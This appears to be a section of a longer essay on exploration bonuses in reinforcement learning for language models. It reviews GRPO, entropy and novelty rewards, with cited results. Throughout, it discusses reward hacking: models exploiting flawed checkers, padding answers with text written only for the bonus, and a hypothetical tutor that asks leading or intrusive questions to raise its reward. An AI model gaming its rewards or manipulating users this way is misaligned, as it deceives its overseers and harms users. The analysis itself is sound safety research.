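Neither Anthropic's research nor this proposal tests exploration rewards. The models in Anthropic's research exploited the scoring of their tasks and received no extra reward for novelty. The proposal concerns which motives training reinforces, whereas an exploration bonus affects which actions a model tries. The bonus could still matter indirectly by leading a model to exploits it would otherwise have missed, as happened with the agents in NetHack. But a bonus calculated from actions alone can't influence the motive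 behind them. A model that tries an odd solution out of confusion visits the same states, and receives the same bonus, as one that tries it as a deliberate exploit.

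## Exploration rewards in the training of language models

Since 2025, researchers have been adding exploration rewards to the training of language models to counter a side effect of a successful method. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes out its reasoning and a final answer, and a program checks the answer. A right answer typically earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. A common algorithm, GRPO, has the model answer each question several times and gives each answer a score called its advantage:

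A = (r − average r) / (standard deviation of r)

The average and standard deviation cover only the answers to that question. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

Rewarding a language model for correct final answers raises its accuracy but reduces the variety of its answers. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, counted the training questions that a model solved at least once during training. The model at first solved more questions than a copy without this training that was given the same number of attempts, but it ended up solving fewer. The trained model also gave fewer different answers than the copy to questions it had never solved, even though every answer to such a question receives the same reward and so provides no direct training signal.

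In *Count Counts*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write database queries and tested it on a separate set of problems. GRPO raised the share of problems the model got right with its single most likely answer from 69.0 to 74.7 percent, but lowered the share it solved at least once in 16 tries from 94.6 to 82.9 percent. Adding an exploration bonus raised the two figures to 78.0 and 85.6 percent, recovering just under a quarter of the drop in the 16-try figure.

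### States, visits and novelty in text

In *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe how the usual decision process applies to text. The state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, and the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word). Adding that token to the text gives the next state. The reward usually comes only at the end, and designers commonly set the discount factor to 1 because every answer has a limited length.

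When a language model only writes text, the current text and the token it chooses fully determine the next state. Its environment therefore has no outside source of randomness, such as the noisy television that can distract an agent rewarded for seeking surprise. But the model can produce noise itself by writing random characters, and a bonus for surprising text may reward it for doing so.

Counting visits is also harder in text than in a maze. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵ sequences of three tokens, which means that a long answer almost never repeats exactly. In *CDE*, Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) tried converting each answer into a numerical summary, sorting the summaries into cells and counting the answers in each cell. Most answers landed in the same cell or neighbouring ones, so the counts barely distinguished one line of reasoning from another.

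Zhang and colleagues instead estimate counts with coin flips. Each time a state occurs, the algorithm labels it with 20 random values of +1 or −1 and trains a second network to predict them. The network can't predict random values, so it learns to output the average of the labels for that state. After n visits, the square of each average has an expected value of 1/n, so the algorithm can estimate the count from the size of the network's output. Because the network gives similar outputs for similar text, a state it has never seen can be treated as familiar.

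Song and colleagues avoid the problem by counting only final answers. They reward each answer with the usual count bonus, 1/√N, where N is the number of times the model has given that answer to that question. This is practical because the untrained models gave fewer than 50 different answers per question on average, even with many attempts.

Dai and colleagues measure how surprising an answer is to the model that wrote it:

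B = −(1/T) Σₜ log π(oₜ | q, o₁ … oₜ₋₁)

Here q is the question, oₜ is the token at position t, and T is the length of the answer. B is about 0.11 if the model gave every token a probability of 0.9, and about 0.69 if it gave every token a probability of 0.5.

These bonuses reward different things. A familiar proof in odd wording would earn a high surprise bonus but no bonus for a rare final answer. A new proof of a common answer might also earn no bonus if the designer counted only final answers.

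### One entropy bonus, two datasets

An entropy bonus doesn't require counting anything, but its effect can be hard to predict. The company Mistral tried one while developing its Magistral reasoning models. *Magistral* (Rastogi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports tests on a model with 3 billion parameters. Entropy fell despite the bonus when the model trained on mathematics alone, but rose excessively when it trained on mathematics and code with the same bonus weight.

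A designer who had tuned the weight on mathematics would have had no warning of this. The same problem arises when a designer chooses an exploration bonus in rooms without a television, but here a routine change of training data was enough to cause it.

Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, explains why entropy bonuses that help in games and robotics often do little for language models. In a bound on how far a trained model can fall short of the best one, the bonus adds a term

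λH log(|A| / |A*|^(1/H))

where λ is the weight, H is the length of an answer, |A| is the number of possible tokens, and |A*| is the number of best answers. Suppose there is one best answer of 1,000 tokens, the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, and λ is 0.001. The term is then 0.001 × 1,000 × 11.5 = 11.5, far more than the reward of 1 for being right. This is a worst case, but it shows how a weight that looks negligible can matter over a long answer.

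An entropy bonus weight that works at first may also fail later. In one of Shen's training runs, entropy was stable for about 200 steps and then fluctuated drastically. Shen's remedy calculates entropy only over tokens to which the model already assigns fairly high probability, and automatically lowers the weight when entropy gets too high. This method did better than the alternatives on several mathematics tests.

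Mistral dropped the bonus and changed the learning rule instead. GRPO stops pushing a token's probability up once an update has raised it by a set proportion. Mistral increased that proportion, adjusting it by hand between 26 and 28 percent, so that rare tokens could gain more probability in each update. In the tests with the small model, this kept entropy up on mathematics, but entropy fell on mathematics plus code.

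Changing this limit affects what a model learns but adds nothing to the reward. The task reward still determines which answers score best, so a model has no exploration reward to exploit. Mistral's account is more direct evidence about industry practice than most of the other experiments, because the company released the resulting models.

### A cap on the reward for surprise

Dai and colleagues warn that a bonus for surprise could lead to reward hacking, with a model writing unusual but inaccurate answers. They therefore limit the bonus to a fraction of the task reward:

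r̃ = r + ω·min(|r|/κ, αB)

r is the task reward and B is the surprise defined above. A larger κ lowers the cap, α sets how quickly the bonus reaches it, and the weight ω falls during training.

Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, with κ = 4 and ω = 1. The bonus can then add at most 0.25. A right answer therefore scores at least 1 and a wrong one at most −0.75, so a wrong answer can't outscore a right one, however novel it is.

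Even with the cap, the model can earn more reward by giving up some accuracy. A familiar approach that is right with probability p has an expected reward of 2p − 1, ignoring any small bonus. A surprising approach that always earns the full bonus and is right with probability p′ has an expected reward of 2p′ − 0.75. The surprising approach therefore earns more on average whenever p′ is greater than p − 0.125, even if it is almost 12.5 percentage points less accurate.

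When the model never gets a question right, GRPO can also undo the cap on the reward, because it normalizes rewards within each group and so can turn a small difference into a large advantage. Suppose all eight answers in a group are wrong, and one earns −0.75 for being surprising while the others earn −1. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the surprising answer an advantage of about 2.65, the same as if it had been the only right answer in the group.

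This may be useful exploration, since the model has to try something new on a question it can't solve. But on such questions it learns only to be surprising. A designer can avoid this by discarding groups in which every answer is wrong, as Mistral did, but then the bonus doesn't help on the hardest questions.

Song and colleagues dealt with a similar problem in groups where every answer is correct. Their later methods can penalise common answers as well as reward rare ones, so they would eventually penalise the model for a correct answer it had given many times. Song and colleagues therefore give no exploration reward in these groups.

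In experiments by Dai and colleagues on a model with 4 billion parameters, the effect of the exploration bonus depended on its timing. The model averaged 48.2 percent across four mathematics tests both without the bonus and with a constant weight on it. With a high weight that dropped abruptly later in training, it averaged 50.6 percent. This schedule, which worked best, also removed the bonus, although habits the model had already formed could outlast it.

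Under ordinary training, the model gradually became as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. The bonus also prevented this, because a wrong answer earned less when the model was sure of it than when it was unsure.

### Filtering out text written for the bonus

Zhang and colleagues found that the passages earning the highest bonuses included new lines of reasoning and specialised mathematical terms. They also included Python code and its supposed output, although the model had no way to run code. Such text is novel but doesn't help solve the problem.

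The method keeps the bonus only for the tokens where it is highest in each answer, then removes it from any of those tokens that are isolated rather than in a run. An optional third filter removes bonuses for irrelevant material, such as repetition, needless code, or rare characters, that the model writes only because it is rewarded.

The method also prevents long answers from earning more simply by being long. It averages the squared bonuses over the length of the answer and takes the square root. If each of 10,000 tokens has a bonus of 1, the result is 1, whereas adding the bonuses would give 10,000.

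Finally, they cap the bonus after GRPO has calculated the advantage. The bonus can increase a positive advantage, or shrink a negative one, by at most a set fraction. If every answer is wrong, every advantage is zero, so the bonus has no effect. This closes the loophole in the cap on rewards, but it also removes the bonus from questions the model has never solved.

On six mathematics tests, the method modestly raised GRPO's average accuracy, from 40.5 to 42.2 percent, and the average share of problems solved within several tries, from 65.8 to 67.4 percent. The third filter works only against tricks that designers have noticed or foreseen.

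A model that earns a bonus for rare answers could keep its usual reasoning and put a random number at the end. To prevent this, Song and colleagues train on the reasoning but exclude the final answer from the update, so the model isn't directly reinforced for writing a rare answer.

Even with this precaution, the plain bonus improved results on training questions but not consistently on test questions. One likely reason is that it keeps rewarding known mistakes. An answer that the checker has already marked wrong still earns half the original bonus on its fourth appearance, although the model has nothing more to learn from submitting it. Results on test questions improved more consistently when the researchers subtracted a fixed amount from the bonus, which penalized common answers.

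### Rewarding novelty only in correct answers

A stricter safeguard is to give no bonus to wrong answers. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on four kinds of logic puzzle and tested it on hard mathematics. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model proposed tentative ideas 70 percent less often when solving mathematics problems, and backed out of failed approaches 80 percent less often.

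To counter this, they used a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. The novelty score s of an answer is the average surprise of its 100 most surprising tokens, as judged by the frozen copy. A correct answer then earns a bonus of

0.1 × (s − average s) / (standard deviation of s)

The average and standard deviation cover only correct answers to the same puzzle, and the bonus stays between −0.2 and 0.2. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

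| Training | Hard mathematics, one try | Hard mathematics, 32 tries | Bridges | Pattern | Undead | Galaxies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 2.7 | 23.0 | 28.0 | 34.3 | 22.5 | 45.0 |
| Task reward alone | 2.8 | 29.0 | 79.5 | 53.5 | 57.0 | 65.0 |
| With the novelty bonus | 3.2 | 36.0 | 46.0 | 66.7 | 47.0 | 67.5 |

The bonus clearly helped the model find at least one right answer in 32 tries at hard mathematics problems. It barely affected the first try, so a user would need a way to tell which of the 32 answers was right to get most of the benefit. The model also did much worse on Bridges and somewhat worse on Undead, two of the puzzles it had trained on. Even a bonus limited to correct answers can therefore reduce performance on the tasks a model is trained on.

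The reason for the improvement is only partly clear. The model trained with the bonus solved 16 mathematics problems that the other model did not, with 24 successful attempts across those problems. Only three of those attempts contained the patterns of changing course that the researchers had linked to the bonus.

One advantage of measuring novelty with a frozen model is that the standard stays fixed during training. But if the checker has a flaw, the frozen model may keep rating answers that exploit it as novel, however common they become. Suppose eight answers pass the check and each receives a reward of 1 before the novelty bonus. Some exploit the flaw, and the frozen model gives all of these the same high novelty score and all the honest answers the same low one.

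| Cheats among the eight | Reward for a cheat | Reward for an honest answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| 7 | 1.04 | 0.80 |

The first cheating answer gets a large bonus because it is unusual. As cheating answers become more common, their bonus shrinks, but the penalty for honest answers grows. If the bonus were for answers that are rare at the time, the last honest answer would get the large bonus instead.

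In NetHack's oracle task, an extra reward helped an agent find a flaw in the task reward. Limiting the extra reward to correct answers doesn't prevent this, because a wrong answer that passes the checker also earns it. It could also make the consequences worse, since models that learned to exploit their scoring have later misbehaved in other settings.

### Doing without a bonus

The pessimistic argument assumes that highly capable agents need an exploration reward for at least part of their training. Current practice gives some reason to doubt this. Mistral's decision is one example, and Shen notes that widely used algorithms for language models, including GRPO, leave out the entropy bonus that was common in games and robotics.

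In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested an exploration reward on a model that could search a small set of documents. Some questions required two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. The model received a reward of 0.1 if it retrieved a set of documents that no other attempt in the same batch had retrieved. The researchers counted how many of 100 two-search questions each model could solve at least once in 64 tries.

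The original model solved 77 questions. After training on the task reward alone, it solved 81, gaining five and losing one. After training with the bonus, it solved 78, gaining four and losing three.

This is weak evidence against the bonus, because a memory conflict on the shared computers stopped the run with the bonus after 700 of its 1,000 steps. The run without a bonus also scored only 78 at step 850, so the shorter training could explain the whole difference. Zhai and colleagues describe the comparison as indicative and plan to repeat it.

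A better reason to doubt that the bonus was necessary is that the model explored widely without it. In 64 attempts at a question, the original model used about 40 different sequences of searches on average. After training on the task reward alone, it used about 45, so the narrowing found in mathematics didn't occur here.

On current evidence, language models can improve a lot without an exploration reward, though a well-designed one sometimes helps. Most of the experiments used models with no more than 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the strongest models in use. The experiments do not show whether larger models trained on longer tasks will need an exploration reward.

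### When no program can check the answer

In mathematics, designers have built several safeguards into exploration rewards. They limit the size of the bonus, remove it during training, filter out irrelevant text, or give it only for correct answers. Most of these methods still depend on a task reward that can distinguish good answers from bad ones. Song and colleagues say that their methods currently apply only where answers can be checked and the number of possible answers is manageable.

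For essays, advice and most conversation, no program can reliably check whether an answer is correct, so developers use a reward model trained on human preferences, or another language model, as a judge. If the judge gives a persuasive falsehood a high score, the falsehood earns the full exploration bonus even when the bonus is capped at a quarter of the task reward, because the judge also sets that reward. A rule meant to give the bonus only to correct answers then gives it to any answer the judge scores highly.

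The problem also arises in automated red-teaming, where one model writes prompts intended to make another model misbehave. A novelty bonus encourages the first model to find many kinds of weakness, but strings of nonsense also earn the bonus. Designers therefore add a penalty for gibberish. The penalty does not catch fluent prompts that get harmless replies which the judge wrongly marks as harmful.

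A designer could also reward a model for curiosity about its user. Suppose a tutoring model estimates which of four ways of learning suits a student best, and after each message it receives a reward equal to the change in the probability it assigns to the correct one. The intermediate changes cancel, as they do when progress is measured on fixed test data. If the model starts at 0.25 and ends at 0.9, it earns 0.65 in total, however long the conversation lasts. This works in training with a simulated student, because the designer knows which way of learning suits that student.

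With a real student, the designer may not know how the student learns best. If the model is instead rewarded for confidence in its own guess, it can earn the reward by asking leading questions until the student agrees. It could even encourage the student to adopt the habits it had predicted. Either way, its confidence would rise even if it had learned nothing about what works best for the student.

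Knowing the right answer wouldn't prevent intrusions on privacy. Questions about the student's health or family might slightly improve the model's guess without affecting the quality of the lesson. If the task reward covers only the lesson, even a tiny bonus favours asking such questions, just as it favoured opening parcels at night.
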